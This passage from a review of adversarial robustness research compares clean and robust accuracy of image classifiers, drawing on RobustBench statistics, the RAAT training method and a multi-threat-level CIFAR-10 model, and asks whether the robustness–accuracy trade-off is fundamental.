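A single network that matched both the specialist in adversarial robustness and the specialist in natural shifts would show that the data don't force the trade-off, at least for the dataset and threat model tested. For a fair comparison, all three networks would need the same architecture and training data. The single network would also have to use the same weights for every image, without information about whether an attacker had changed the image, and keep its robust accuracy under strong attacks.

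To match both ViT-B/16 specialists, a single network would need 82.64% clean and 56.19% robust accuracy. For natural shifts, it would also need about 28% on ImageNet-A, like the nominal network, and 59% on Conflict Stimuli, like the adversarially trained one. No soup in the experiments above reaches all four scores. The two-token network reaches high clean and high robust accuracy only in different modes, and merged CLIP networks still trade one for the other. These failures don't prove that such a network is impossible.

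Published robust models are not there yet either. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of nominal models. The closest comparison uses the same architecture, or a related one where no nominal score was available:

| Dataset and threat model | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, same or related architecture | Mean gap, same architecture only |
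|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Two models beat their nominal counterparts, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Both are weak exceptions, because the CIFAR-10 comparison uses a related architecture rather than the same one, and Bunzel took the nominal ImageNet scores from original training recipes, although improved recipes exist for some architectures.

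On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best nominal score rose from 87.54% to 91.00%. The gap narrowed from about 25 points to more than 13, which suggests that the trade-off reflects the limits of current methods rather than a fundamental one, but the gap is still large. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, the model closest to the best nominal score is MixedNUTS, which combines a robust and a non-robust classifier.

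RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024, so these comparisons leave out recent work. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

Adversarial training seems to lose some clean accuracy without gaining robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed the final robustness, and at a suitable strength it raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

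Their method, RAAT, uses a smaller, fixed budget for the fragile images. It also adds a penalty based on two altered copies of each image, x₁ and x₂, and their attacked versions, x₁′ and x₂′. The network's prediction for a blend of the attacked copies should match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones:

f(λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′) ≈ λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂).

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 58.53% and robust accuracy from 25.02% to 25.65%. Raising both together is the right kind of evidence that the earlier scores were not a limit, but the gains are small. Bunzel lists 93.02% clean accuracy for a nominal ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is still more than 9 points above RAAT.

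With the same architecture, Generalist is 5.4 points better than RAAT on clean CIFAR-10 images and 1.9 points worse under attack, so the newer method is not clearly ahead.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports scores much closer to those of both specialists. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on a mix of unperturbed images and attacks of many sizes reached 94.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.27% at ε = 8/255. Its clean accuracy is about 1.8 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel gives for a nominal network of the same architecture, and its robust accuracy is about 2.7 points below the 50.96% that Wang and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained one.

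If one fixed classifier achieves both scores without knowing the size of the attack, and the robust score holds under AutoAttack, then most of the usual trade-off on CIFAR-10 comes from the methods used and is not fundamental. However, the robust specialist in this comparison is ordinary. Robust self-training with extra unlabelled images brought the same architecture to 63.1% accuracy under an attack weaker than AutoAttack, and matching that score at 94% clean accuracy would be much harder.
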